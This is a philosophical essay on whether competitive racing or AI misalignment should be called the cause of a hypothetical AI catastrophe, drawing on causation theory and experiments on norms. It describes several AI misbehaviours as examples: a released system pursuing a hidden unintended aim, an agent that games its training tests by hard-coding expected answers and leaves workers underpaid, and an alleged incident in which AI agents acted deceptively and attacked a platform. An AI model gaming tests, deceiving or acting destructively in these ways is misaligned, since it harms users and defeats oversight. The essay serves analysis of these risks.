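# Racing or misalignment as the cause of an AI catastrophe: how the answer depends on what counts as normal

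## Two necessary conditions and three kinds of norm

Causal selection means picking one of several conditions that an event needed and calling it "the cause". The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe give the stock example in *Cause and Norm* (2009): people say that a spark caused a fire and treat the oxygen as background, although the fire needed both. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré influentially proposed that people pick the abnormal condition, but "abnormal" can mean unusual, against the rules, or broken. This ambiguity matters little for sparks, but it matters more for a kind of disaster that worries many people who work on artificial intelligence, in which a company rushes out a system to beat its competitors and the system turns out to have aims the company never meant it to have. If the disaster needed both the rush and the unintended aims, which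 of them, if either, should people call the cause, and which kind of norm should they use to decide?

### One scenario

A developer has trained a powerful AI system and planned three months of safety testing. Two weeks in, its managers learn that a rival is about to release a comparable system. They fear losing customers, so they stop the tests and release their system first. The system has an aim that nobody at the company intended. Full testing would have revealed this aim, and the managers would then not have released the system. After its release, the system pursues the aim, and a catastrophe follows.

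Two further details make this case simpler than real ones will be. The unintended aim already existed when the managers heard about the rival, so the hurry let the fault through but did not create it. The rival's system has no such aim, so it would not have caused the same catastrophe anyway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, treats competition largely as a pressure that acts through other factors, such as how much a system is evaluated and when it is released, and requires evidence of those effects in each setting.

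It is easy to see how competition could rush safety testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed an April 2025 Financial Times story about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Testers had spent six months on the company's GPT-4 model but had only days for its newer o3. People involved called the work less thorough, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. These accounts describe shorter tests but do not establish whether a short test ever missed a dangerous aim in a model.

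"Racing" here means developing or releasing AI faster than adequate safety work allows, for fear that rivals will get ahead. A company that releases early because it finished its tests early is not racing in this sense.

"Misalignment" means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways it can arise. Sometimes the goal people give a system only approximates the one they have in mind. In other cases the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

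Some definitions of misalignment are wider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows the relevant intentions to be those of users or of society as a whole, and *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses a risk category that includes conflict with ethical standards. The narrow definition keeps the two conditions separate. Under a definition as wide as these, a system that faithfully carried out a reckless developer's wishes could count as misaligned, and it would be hard to separate the developer's failing from the system's.

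Misalignment also has to be separate from the harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none, so nobody can infer misalignment from a bad outcome alone. In the scenario, the system counts as misaligned because of its aim, which the cancelled tests would have found whether or not it led to a catastrophe.

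### Why the but-for test leaves a tie

A but-for condition is something without which the outcome would not have happened. In the job-discrimination case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) described the test for such a condition as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Racing and misalignment are each a but-for condition of the catastrophe, which would not have happened if either had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. Without the racing, the managers would have finished the tests, found the system's misaligned aim and not released it. If they had raced but the system had not been misaligned, they would have released a half-tested system that happened to do what they intended.

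Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, write this pattern of dependence as an equation. Their example is a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. For the AI case, let R stand for racing, M for misalignment and C for the catastrophe, and give each the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Then

C = min(R, M)

which says that C takes the lower of the two values, and so equals 1 only when R and M both do. Swap R and M and nothing changes. Whatever makes one of them "the cause" has to come from outside the equation.

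Courts are used to events with more than one necessary condition, or "but-for cause." The U.S. Supreme Court said that if one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, each might be called a but-for cause of their collision. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022) adds that a but-for cause need not be the sole cause or a primary one.

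The but-for test has a known weakness in cases where either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose two hunters independently shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. By the but-for test, neither hunter caused his death, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* uses this case to show that the test can clash with intuitive judgements of responsibility. The AI scenario makes the rival's system harmless to avoid the same problem, which would arise if the rival were ready to release an equally dangerous system on the same day.

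Some philosophers count every necessary condition equally as a cause. Anyone who thinks there is something right about calling the spark, rather than the oxygen, the cause of a fire has to find another difference between them. An obvious one is that oxygen is nearly always present, unlike sparks.

### Three ways to be abnormal

A *statistical norm* is what usually happens in some group of cases, called the reference class. A day that is much colder than usual for the time of year departs from a statistical norm. The choice of reference class matters because a temperature that is unusual for July may be ordinary for January.

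A *prescriptive norm* is what ought to happen under a moral, legal or institutional rule. In many communities, interrupting a speaker during a talk breaks such a norm, and would still break it even if people did it every week.

A *norm of proper functioning* specifies how an artefact or an organ should work. A car engine that stalls at every junction violates such a norm, and so does a heart with a faulty valve. The engine has done nothing morally wrong, as Halpern and Hitchcock remark, but it fails to meet a standard. Hitchcock and Knobe count these norms as prescriptive. For the AI case, it helps to separate them from rules of conduct, because the engine's failure looks closer to misalignment and the interrupter's looks closer to racing.

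The difference between frequency and rules is clearest when most people break a rule. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. The professors usually take them anyway, despite her repeated emails. When Professor Smith takes a pen, his act is statistically normal for a professor in that department but prescriptively abnormal.

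The reverse also happens. Writing with the left hand is unusual and breaks no sensible rule, but less than a hundred years ago teachers often forced left-handed pupils to use their right. Halpern and Hitchcock use this example to show how easily people go from "most people do it this way" to "this is the way to do it".

Racing could be like the pens. If every leading developer hurries, then hurrying is usual, and a rule may forbid it all the same. Here is how the two conditions look at first sight against each kind of norm:

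| Kind of norm | Racing | Misalignment | Condition that seems abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical norm | Seems usual, since competing firms often hurry | Seems unusual, at least in a form that could lead to catastrophe | Misalignment |
| Prescriptive norm (rules of conduct) | Seems to breach a duty to test properly before release | Seems to breach no duty, since the system itself has none | Racing |
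| Norm of proper functioning | Does not seem to be a malfunction; the managers chose it | Seems to be a malfunction, since the system does not work as its developer meant | Misalignment |

All of these entries are first impressions and could be wrong. The first row depends on the reference class. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that existing systems sometimes act against the intentions of developers and users, and cites an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. If misbehaviour on that scale belongs in the same group as the scenario's hidden aim, misalignment starts to look fairly ordinary. The second row assumes that some rule required the missing ten weeks of tests.

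The results in the lower two rows also depend partly on the definitions. The definition of "racing" contains the word "adequate", and that of "misalignment" contains "intend", so each term includes a standard before anyone looks at the facts. Only the statistical row avoids this problem. Misalignment's filling two of the three cells in the last column is no reason to favor it, because nothing so far gives the three kinds of norm equal weight. People may not even keep the three kinds separate. Hitchcock and Knobe hold that people merge frequency and rules into one overall sense of what is normal.

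### What hangs on the choice

The cause people name for an accident tends to shape how they try to prevent the next one. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that people who discuss AI accidents look mainly at the last step before the harm and propose remedies for that step alone. Its example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed brittle vision systems. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Someone who blames the vision system will hire better engineers, while someone who blames the pressure on the engineers will want to change the incentives, perhaps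 through regulation or liability.

The Uber case only partly parallels the scenario. The Uber investigation weakened the case for the first suspected cause, because the car had detected the victim in time. In the scenario, more facts about what happened will not rule out either suspected cause or decide between them.

Experts face the same choice when they classify risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, with "competitive dynamics" and "AI misalignment" listed separately. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of such harm between 2025 and 2030 at about 17 per cent for each risk. With pragmatic mitigations, the figures fell to 7 per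 cent for competitive dynamics and 9 per cent for misalignment. These are averages of opinion, and adding them together would double-count any catastrophe that needed both conditions. The list comes from an earlier classification that put each documented risk under its single most relevant heading, and putting a case like the scenario under one heading already involves some causal selection.

Legal liability often depends on causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an insurer, which pays only if an event of the type in the policy caused the loss. If a policy covered software faults but excluded losses from skipped safety procedures, the developer in the scenario would call the misalignment the cause and the insurer would call the racing the cause, and neither would need to lie.

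But causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers, for instance, can be liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. A court could in principle make the developer pay even if everybody agreed to call misalignment the cause. In practice, harms from AI are also hard to trace to particular design choices, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

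The disagreement is loudest over blame. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had reached the public internet and carried out the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI systems as science fiction. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Yet it also says that these models behave unpredictably and can take deceptive and destructive actions to finish their tasks. The complaint therefore describes both the models' misbehaviour and the company's conduct, but blames the conduct. Its claims are still allegations, and the alleged conduct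 is careless testing, which a company can do even if it has no rivals.

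## The case for misalignment as the unusual condition

The simplest argument for calling misalignment the cause is that it seems to be the rarer of the two conditions. The theory behind this argument comes from Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). Judges often say they settle questions of causation by common sense, and Hart and Honoré tried to work out the principles behind that common sense.

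They were describing how people choose causes, not trying to show that people choose well. The legal scholar Andrew Summers notes in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018) that they even allowed that people who fully understood these principles might no longer want to follow them. So if misalignment is the cause by these principles, people will probably tend to call it the cause, but that doesn't settle whether they should.

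### Voluntary acts and abnormal conditions

Hart and Honoré start with the conditions that the outcome needed. The but-for test fails in cases like the two hunters, so they use a broader test, which Honoré describes in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A condition passes if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough for the outcome. Each hunter's shot passes, and so do racing and misalignment.

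Most conditions that pass are not what people would ordinarily call causes. To be a cause, a condition must also be either a voluntary human act or something abnormal. It is normal if it belongs to the "usual state or mode of operation of the thing under inquiry". In *Causation Outside the Law*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (1992) explains this with a car that crashes because its brakes fail. The running engine was also necessary for the crash, but engines run on every ordinary drive, so the brake failure is the cause and the running engine is a mere condition. Hart and Honoré reason that a cause should make the difference between the accident and things going on as usual.

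What is usual varies from place to place. Oxygen is only a condition of a house fire, but if a fire breaks out in a laboratory built to keep oxygen out, the oxygen can be the cause. Dray (1986) makes the same point with hurricanes in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*. If a hurricane strikes an area that has never had one, people will say it caused the damage, but if the area has them regularly, they will say the cause was the residents' failure to protect their houses.

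What counts as normal also varies with who is asking. Hart and Honoré imagine a famine in India that required both a drought and the government's failure to store food. A peasant who is used to a government that stores nothing might say the drought caused it. The World Food Authority might say the government caused it, because other governments build up reserves. Their other example is a man with a stomach ulcer who eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife is used to the ulcer and blames the parsnips, while his doctor, who knows that most people can eat parsnips safely, blames the ulcer.

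The usual state also doesn't have to be a natural one. They say that what is normal is "very often an artefact of human habit, custom, or convention". Racing could therefore be normal in their sense, even though it is nothing like a law of nature.

A later event can replace an earlier one as the cause. Suppose someone throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second person caused the forest fire. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would trace the fire to the cigarette. Summers reports that when the psychologist John McClure and colleagues later tested versions of this story, participants rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than the wind.

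### Why abnormality has to decide

The voluntary acts that matter most in this account are those "intended to bring about what in fact happens". The managers in the AI scenario deliberately stopped the tests and released the system, but they did so to keep their customers. Racing is therefore not a voluntary act of this kind.

Lipton's looser summary of the account requires only a voluntary act. On his wording, the managers' decision could be a cause however common such decisions are, and misalignment would at best be another cause alongside it. The managers might reply that their rival left them no choice. Dray explains that for Hart and Honoré an act is not fully voluntary if someone does it under threat, or because it is the one real option in a difficult situation. He adds that assessing such an excuse requires judging how much the threatened interests matter, since a drawn gun excuses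 more than the prospect of a frown. Losing customers is worse than a frown but much less serious than a gun, so the managers' excuse looks weak. But Hart and Honoré's own wording is narrower, and under it the managers need no excuse, because they did not intend the catastrophe.

The AI system may in some sense pursue its aim deliberately, but Hart and Honoré give this special place only to deliberate human acts. Extending it to AI systems would provide a quick argument that misalignment was the cause, at least if the catastrophe was part of what the system aimed at. The system would then be like the person with the petrol, whose deliberate act counts as the cause instead of the earlier carelessness. Without that extension, misalignment is the condition of a machine, like the failed brakes, and can be the cause only if it is abnormal.

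The rule about later events does not rule out racing as a cause either, because the hidden aim already existed when the managers decided to race. Hart and Honoré distinguish an abnormality that already exists when someone acts from one that arises afterwards. A blow that kills someone with an unusually thin skull is still the cause of death, but a blow that only stuns someone is not the cause if a falling tree then kills him. The hidden aim is like the thin skull in this respect. Racing is ruled out as a cause only if it is normal.

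### Competition as the oxygen of AI development

A hypothetical developer has released twenty systems. Each time, a rival was close behind and managers cut the tests short. Nineteen of the releases did no great harm, and the twentieth led to a catastrophe. Racing cannot explain what was different about the twentieth release, because the developer was racing every time. Only the twentieth system had the hidden aim. Hart and Honoré say that factors present both in a disaster and in normal functioning "would explain nothing". Racing is such a factor in this developer's history, as oxygen is in a house fire.

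Racing can be a mere condition, like oxygen, even though managers choose to race. On Hart and Honoré's account, once that choice fails to count as a voluntary act of the required kind, it no longer matters that it was a choice. The running engine is a mere condition even though the driver started it. Similarly, if firms habitually hurry, that habit can set what is normal.

I think this is the best case for misalignment that can be built from their account, but it needs two assumptions about the facts.

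The first is that the developer usually hurries. In the original scenario, it cut its planned tests short. If it usually finishes its tests, then stopping early was unusual for this developer, and racing is as abnormal as misalignment. The comparison with oxygen would then hold only if we looked at the whole industry and found that its members often cut their planned tests short. Showing that they always have competitors would not be enough, because a firm can compete without cutting its tests.

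The argument also assumes that dangerous hidden aims are rare. If they turned up in trained systems as regularly as hurricanes do in some coastal towns, the unusual condition would be a developer releasing a system without checking for them, and the same account would favour racing as the cause. The argument therefore depends on evidence about how common each condition is.

### The engineer and the regulator

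People can agree about how common the two conditions are and still disagree about what is normal, as the peasant and the World Food Authority do. Suppose an engineer has worked at three leading developers, all of which shortened their tests whenever a rival got close. The engineer has seen many rushed releases but never a released system with a hidden aim like this one, and so will blame the catastrophe on the hidden aim, much as the peasant blames the drought.

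Suppose an AI regulator used to regulate medicines, where a company has to finish its trials before it sells a drug. The regulator expects some newly trained systems to have faults, just as the Authority expects some years to be dry, and regards testing as the ordinary way to deal with those faults. The regulator finds it unusual that a company stopped testing after two weeks, and so will say that racing was the cause.

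The engineer and the regulator both have their facts right, but the engineer compares this release with others in the industry, while the regulator compares this industry with others. Hart and Honoré can explain why each gives the answer they do, but not which comparison a public inquiry should use.

Dray argues that this choice involves a value judgement. In his reading of the famine case, the Authority compares the Indian government with what governments do, "or even what they ought to do", where droughts are frequent, rather than with its own record. The Authority treats the drought as normal because droughts come often enough to oblige a government to prepare for them. The peasant holds the government to a less demanding standard.

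Dray finds a similar disagreement between two historians of the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler's aggressive policies were normal for a country of Germany's potential strength, and that the other powers behaved abnormally by neither keeping Germany weak nor helping it regain its natural weight. He judged what was normal by several centuries of European history, which he summed up as "powers will be powers". Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler was far more aggressive than his predecessors and ignored the means of settling disputes that existed after the Treaty of Versailles. He was judging by a shorter and, he thought, better period.

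The engineer is in effect saying that AI developers are just behaving as developers do. Dray's argument shows that this is not neutral, because the engineer is judging the industry's present conduct by its past conduct. Dray may overstate the point for the peasant, who perhaps knows little about other governments and so has nothing else to compare with. But the engineer can easily find out how other industries test their products, and so needs a reason to compare AI developers only with each other.

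### Whether "normal" means only "usual"

The argument for misalignment also depends on Hart and Honoré meaning "usual" when they write "normal". Summers says that they "focused exclusively" on descriptive abnormality, his term for departures from a statistical norm, and he counts this as a gap in their account. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton objects that courts often look for departures from a required standard, even when those departures are common. Her objection also depends on reading "normal" as "usual". The philosopher Peter Menzies, by contrast, takes Hart and Honoré's norms to include social, moral and legal ones.

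Many of their examples fit Summers's reading. Lightning strikes without anyone breaking a rule, and oxygen is in the air regardless of what anyone thinks should be there. The definition also uses the word "usual", which on its face refers to frequency.

Their treatment of omissions fits Menzies better. They hold that a failure to act can be a cause. In one of their examples, a neighbour who has agreed to look after a house forgets to lock the door, and a thief takes the silver. Plenty of other people also failed to lock the door, but the neighbour is singled out because looking after the house was the neighbour's job. Summers himself quotes their description of such an omission as a failure to act in some way "expected or required by the norm". If the norm can require an act as well as lead people to expect it, at least some of their norms are prescriptive.

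People also expect neighbours to lock doors because neighbours usually do, so a defender of Summers could rightly say that frequency gives the same answer in this example. But the word "required" is hard to explain if only frequency matters, and "exclusively" looks too strong. The passage shows only that Hart and Honoré did not keep to statistical norms, not that every norm in the book is prescriptive.

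The choice of interpretation matters for the AI scenario because racing there includes the developer's omission of ten weeks of tests. On Menzies's reading, a rule requiring those tests would make the omission abnormal however common it was, as with the professors who took pens. Both racing and misalignment would then be abnormal, so the account would no longer imply that misalignment, rather than racing, was the cause.

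However, Menzies's reading, on which "normal" covers several kinds of norm, needs an explanation of what those norms have in common and what happens when they conflict. Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, complains that accounts of causation that rely on normality, including Menzies's, do not analyse the concept. The statistical reading is at least clear once someone has fixed the reference class.

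### Lipton's objection that usual conditions can be causes

Lipton doubts that a cause has to be abnormal. Pneumonia often kills old people, but it can still be the cause of a particular old man's death. Pollution is normal in cities, but it may still explain why Smith, who lives in a city, got lung disease when Jones, a farmer, did not. If Lipton is right, racing could be universal among AI developers and still be a cause of the catastrophe.

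Lipton also thinks that Hart and Honoré misdiagnose their own examples. In his view, the peasant and the Authority are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in a year with normal rain, and the lack of reserves explains why it came to India rather than to a country with reserves. Which factor explains the famine depends on the contrast each inquirer has in mind, and Lipton claims that both factors would still explain it even if both were normal.

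His own account requires a cause to make the outcome significantly more likely and to distinguish the case where it happened from a contrasting case where it did not. The engineer and the regulator fit this account well. Misalignment explains why this rushed release ended in catastrophe when earlier ones did not, while racing explains why this dangerous system reached the public when full testing would have stopped it.

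The requirement that a cause make its effect more likely rules out some but-for conditions. Lipton borrows an example from Hart and Honoré in which a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. Without the speeding, the driver would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry, but the speeding did not make a collision there any more likely. In the scenario, racing did make the catastrophe more likely, because it removed the tests that would have found the misaligned aim. It would be like the speeding if it had only moved the release to an unlucky date.

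Lipton suggests that when people judge how likely a supposed cause made an outcome, they hold fixed everything that happened before it, however strange, but only the normal part of what happened afterwards, unless the person acting foresaw the rest. The hidden aim came before the racing, so it stays fixed when the question is about racing. Given that aim, stopping the tests made a catastrophe much more likely. When the question is about the aim, the racing stays fixed only if it was normal. If developers normally finish their tests, the aim did not make a catastrophe much more likely, since the tests would have caught it. So racing counts as making a catastrophe much more likely whether or not misalignment is normal, but misalignment does only if racing is normal.

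That seems to discount misalignment too much, since the system's aim was still at work when the harm occurred. One solution is to date the misalignment from when the released system began to act on its aim, which places the racing earlier. Either way, the fact that racing is normal is no longer a reason to dismiss it as a cause.

Lipton himself accepts that abnormal effects generally have abnormal causes, because people naturally compare an abnormal event with the normal state of affairs. This gives a defender of Hart and Honoré one reply. A catastrophe is abnormal, and if the normal state of affairs is a rushed release that does no great harm, the comparison picks out misalignment as the cause.

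The defender can also ask why people choose one contrast over another, a question Lipton says his account leaves open. Ideas about what is normal are an obvious possible explanation. The peasant compares this year with other years, rather than India with other countries, perhaps because the peasant takes the government's behaviour for granted. If so, Lipton has explained how abnormality affects the choice of cause but has not replaced abnormality as a factor. His test of likelihood also relies on a judgement of what is normal.

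Lipton's claim that the factors would explain just as well if they were the norm is also open to doubt. He says the parsnips would still explain the man's indigestion if he ate them with every meal. But on Lipton's own account, the parsnips explain why the man is ill at some times and not at others. If every meal included parsnips, his wife would have to imagine a meal without them to make that comparison.

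The same goes for racing. If every developer cut its tests short, anyone who called racing the cause would have to compare the release that led to the catastrophe with a fully tested release that nobody had made. People can easily imagine such a release, but they can also imagine a house without oxygen, and they do not say that oxygen burned the house down. The fully tested release most likely seems worth considering because the developer ought to have finished the tests, which does not depend on how often developers finish them.

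## The case for misalignment as a malfunction

People who blame misalignment can also appeal to a standard for how the system was supposed to work. The system in the scenario did not meet that standard, and this is true no matter how many other systems fail in the same way.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 smoke alarms and 9,000 of them stay silent in smoke. The silent alarms are broken because alarms are meant to warn people, even though silence is statistically normal for this model. Similarly, evidence that dangerous hidden aims were common among AI systems would defeat the argument from rarity, but it would not show that systems with such aims were working properly.

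### Two wires and a battery

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe used a story about a machine to test whether people pick out malfunctions as causes. The machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time, but not if only one does. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both wires touch the battery, and the machine short-circuits.

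Each of the study's 3,422 participants rated one of two statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The statement that the red wire's touching the battery caused the short circuit got an average of 4.9, and the same statement about the black wire got 2.7. Among the 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy, the average ratings were higher for both statements, at 5.3 and 3.5, but they too agreed more with the one about the red wire.

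The short circuit depends on the two wires in the same way that the catastrophe depends on racing and misalignment. If misalignment is like the misplaced red wire, these results suggest that people will call it the cause. Racing matches the black wire less well, because the black wire was where the design put it, and no design calls for a developer to race.

The preference for the red wire is also a matter of degree. *Causal Stories*, a collection of short stories with people's answers to a causal question about each, includes the same machine. Of 25 people, 84 per cent said that the red wire caused the short circuit. In another version, both wires move around, and the black one is supposed to touch the battery only at certain times. There, 72 per cent said that the red wire caused the short circuit, and 48 per cent said that the black one did. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that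 many people will also call a properly working part a cause.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the red wire seems to have touched the battery only once. Its position was probably unusual as well as wrong, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two mattered. To separate them, a study would need to use a machine that fails all the time.

### A lever that often fails

*Causation and norms of proper functioning* (Phillips and Kominsky, 2017) describes such a machine. A vending machine in a university department has levers for pencils and a red lever for erasers. The red lever often malfunctions and produces a broken pencil along with the eraser. An administrative assistant gets a pencil. Professor Smith, who is new and does not know about the fault, pulls the red lever for an eraser and gets a broken pencil too. Later a student needs a pencil for a test and cannot get one.

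The researchers asked some participants which person caused the problem and others which lever did. Participants could choose one or both. They tended to pick the faulty lever over the working one, but did not tend to pick Smith over the assistant. In another version, both levers worked, but Smith knowingly broke a rule against professors taking pencils. Participants then tended to pick Smith over the assistant, but not Smith's lever over the other one.

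The researchers recruited 403 people and analysed the answers of the 258 who passed all the comprehension checks. When asked how likely the malfunction was, participants confirmed that they did not think it unusual. This is better evidence for the malfunction argument than the wires, because people picked the faulty part even though they expected it to fail.

The same two researchers reported four experiments in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019). Earlier work had found that when someone breaks a moral rule, people are more likely to call that person a cause, but no more likely to call the tool the person used a cause. Some researchers took this to mean that prescriptive norms affect causal judgements about people only. The fourth experiment found that malfunctions affect causal judgements about artefacts much as immoral acts affect judgements about people.

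Frequency could still play some part. A failure that is common for one lever can be unusual for levers in general, and participants may have compared the red lever with the many vending machines that work. Someone used to reliable machines might likewise find misalignment abnormal even if most AI systems were misaligned. That person would still be applying a statistical norm, but one based on all machines.

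The vending-machine experiment also never asked participants to choose between a person and a lever, and no version combined a professor who broke a rule with a lever that malfunctioned. The AI scenario, by contrast, sets the managers' conduct against the system's fault. The results do suggest that a norm mainly affects judgements about the person or object it applies to. The same public could therefore give different answers to an inquiry that asks which person caused a catastrophe and one that asks which component did.

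Thinking about how something could have gone differently may also make it seem more of a cause. In another experiment, Phillips and Kominsky used a version of the story in which both levers worked and nobody broke a rule. Participants who were asked to describe how the red lever could have functioned differently rated it about 20 out of 100 as a cause, compared with about 9 among those who only described the story. Thinking about what Smith could have done differently raised Smith's rating from about 18 to 33. These ratings are low, but they suggest that engineers who spend months working out how a system should have behaved may see it as more of a cause for that reason alone.

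### Blaming a wire

Hitchcock and Knobe chose a machine partly to rule out blame, since they thought it clear that "no one could literally blame the red wire". If people pick the red wire as the cause when nobody is at fault, the norm must affect their causal judgement in some way other than through blame.

But across six studies of the machine case with 1,492 participants, *Crossed Wires* (Sytsma, 2021) found that people tended to say the red wire was both responsible and to blame. The norm affected these judgements in the same way as it affected judgements about causes. So the machine case alone cannot refute the view that people choose causes by deciding what to blame.

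Sytsma concludes that participants used "blame" in a way that was "broadly normative, but not distinctively moral". Someone might blame a flat battery for a missed appointment without thinking the battery did anything morally wrong. If Sytsma is right, a narrower version of Hitchcock and Knobe's claim still holds, namely that the machine case involves no *moral* blame. In *Causation, Responsibility, and Typicality*, Sytsma (2020) goes further and treats the ordinary concept of causation as itself partly normative, much like the concept of responsibility.

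The narrower claim is enough for the malfunction argument. Someone can blame the misaligned system for the catastrophe without treating it as a moral agent or excusing the managers. In public, though, the two kinds of blame may be hard to keep apart. In *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues analysed tweets about AI incidents and found that people often held AI systems accountable for bad outcomes but judged humans by their intentions. The managers in the scenario did not intend a catastrophe, so people who judge this way might let them off lightly, even though the malfunction argument gives no reason to do so.

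### What a trained system is supposed to do

In the machine story, each wire has a specified place, but nobody draws up a comparable plan of the inside of a trained AI system. Its developer chooses a training objective, roughly a way of scoring what the system does, and training adjusts the system to score better. The developer may not know what aims the system ends up with. Anyone who says the system malfunctioned therefore has to say what it was supposed to do.

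One answer is that the system was supposed to do what its developer intended. Misalignment is then almost a malfunction by definition, but a system can do something nobody intended without being broken, as when a translation system turns out to write good limericks. To malfunction, a system has to go against what its developer wanted, not just beyond it. Intentions can also be hard to establish, because an engineer and a manager may want different things from the same system, and after a disaster both have a reason to deny that they wanted what it did.

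A published specification is easier to check, because the company wrote it before anything went wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models each describe how the company wants its models to behave, though neither is as exact as a wiring diagram. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimization, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That may well be true, but it is harder to show that a model used poor judgement than that it broke a specific rule.

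This vagueness matters little for a catastrophe, which no sensible reading of "harm minimization" would allow, but it matters more for smaller failures. A company can also rewrite its specification, so the same behaviour could be a malfunction one month and proper functioning the next without any change to the system.

The training objective is the most exact of these standards, but a system can meet it perfectly while doing something its developer never wanted. For example, a developer might train an AI agent to repair software, using the share of automated tests that the repaired program passes as the training objective. The developer hopes this will produce working programs. One training task is to repair a payroll program that underpays overtime. It comes with ten tests, one of which mistakenly checks for the wrong amount.

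A correct repair passes nine of the ten tests and scores 0.9. The agent adds code that recognises the ten test cases and returns the answer each test expects. It scores 1.0, but the program still underpays everyone not in the tests. Training rewards the trick, so the agent learns to use it elsewhere. The developer is hurrying to beat a rival, so it skips the review that would have exposed the trick and releases the agent. A customer uses the agent to repair a real payroll program, and the customer's staff lose wages.

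The agent malfunctioned by the standard of the developer's intention, because the developer wanted programs that work. But it worked perfectly by the standard of the training objective, and an agent that had repaired the training program correctly would have done worse on that objective. If the standard is a published specification, the answer depends on the wording. The agent malfunctioned if the specification required agents to solve the user's actual problem, but not if it required them only to make the tests pass.

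If the agent did its job, its misalignment is not a malfunction, even though the developer did not intend its behavior. The fault then lies in the tests or in the decision to use them as the score. Neither is racing, since a developer with no rivals could have made the same mistakes.

The training objective is probably the wrong standard, though. Developers use scores to get the behaviour they want, much as teachers use exams to get pupils to learn. A pupil who steals the answer sheet may get full marks without learning what the teacher wanted. The developer's intention, or a specification that records it, is a better guide to what the system is for. By that standard, the hidden aim in the original scenario is a malfunction.

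The factory's silent smoke alarms fall short of a standard that engineers know how to meet. But if nobody yet knows how to train a powerful system that reliably has only the aims its developer intended, then saying that a system is "supposed to" have only those aims is closer to stating a goal than to describing a design.

### When someone could have foreseen the fault

The malfunction argument still holds if misalignment is common, but common faults are easier to foresee. Suppose the owner of the alarm factory knows that nine out of ten alarms will stay silent and sells them anyway. The alarms still malfunction, but many people would say the owner caused the deaths in the fires that followed. Evidence that misalignment is common would likewise give people a stronger reason to see whoever released the system, rather than the system, as the cause.

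The vending-machine experiment does not test this reply, because Professor Smith did not know the lever was faulty. The managers in the AI scenario knew more than Smith but less than the factory owner. They did not know about this particular aim, but they had planned three months of safety testing, presumably because they knew a new system might have dangerous faults.

A defender of the malfunction argument can answer that foreseeing a fault does not remove it. People can hold the owner responsible because the owner knew, but the alarms are still broken. Hitchcock and Knobe's practical reason for fixing the faulty part is that restoring a design is less likely to create new problems than working around the fault. That reason applies whether or not anyone foresaw the fault.

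But the company's release process may have malfunctioned too. Hitchcock and Knobe think that some workplace rules act much like norms of proper functioning, even when breaking them is not morally wrong. Under the rules of the factory in their example, Lauren is supposed to oil the machines and Jane is not. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. It would have kept running if either of them had oiled it. In an earlier study by Knobe, people rated the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown at 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the same claim about Jane at 0.37.

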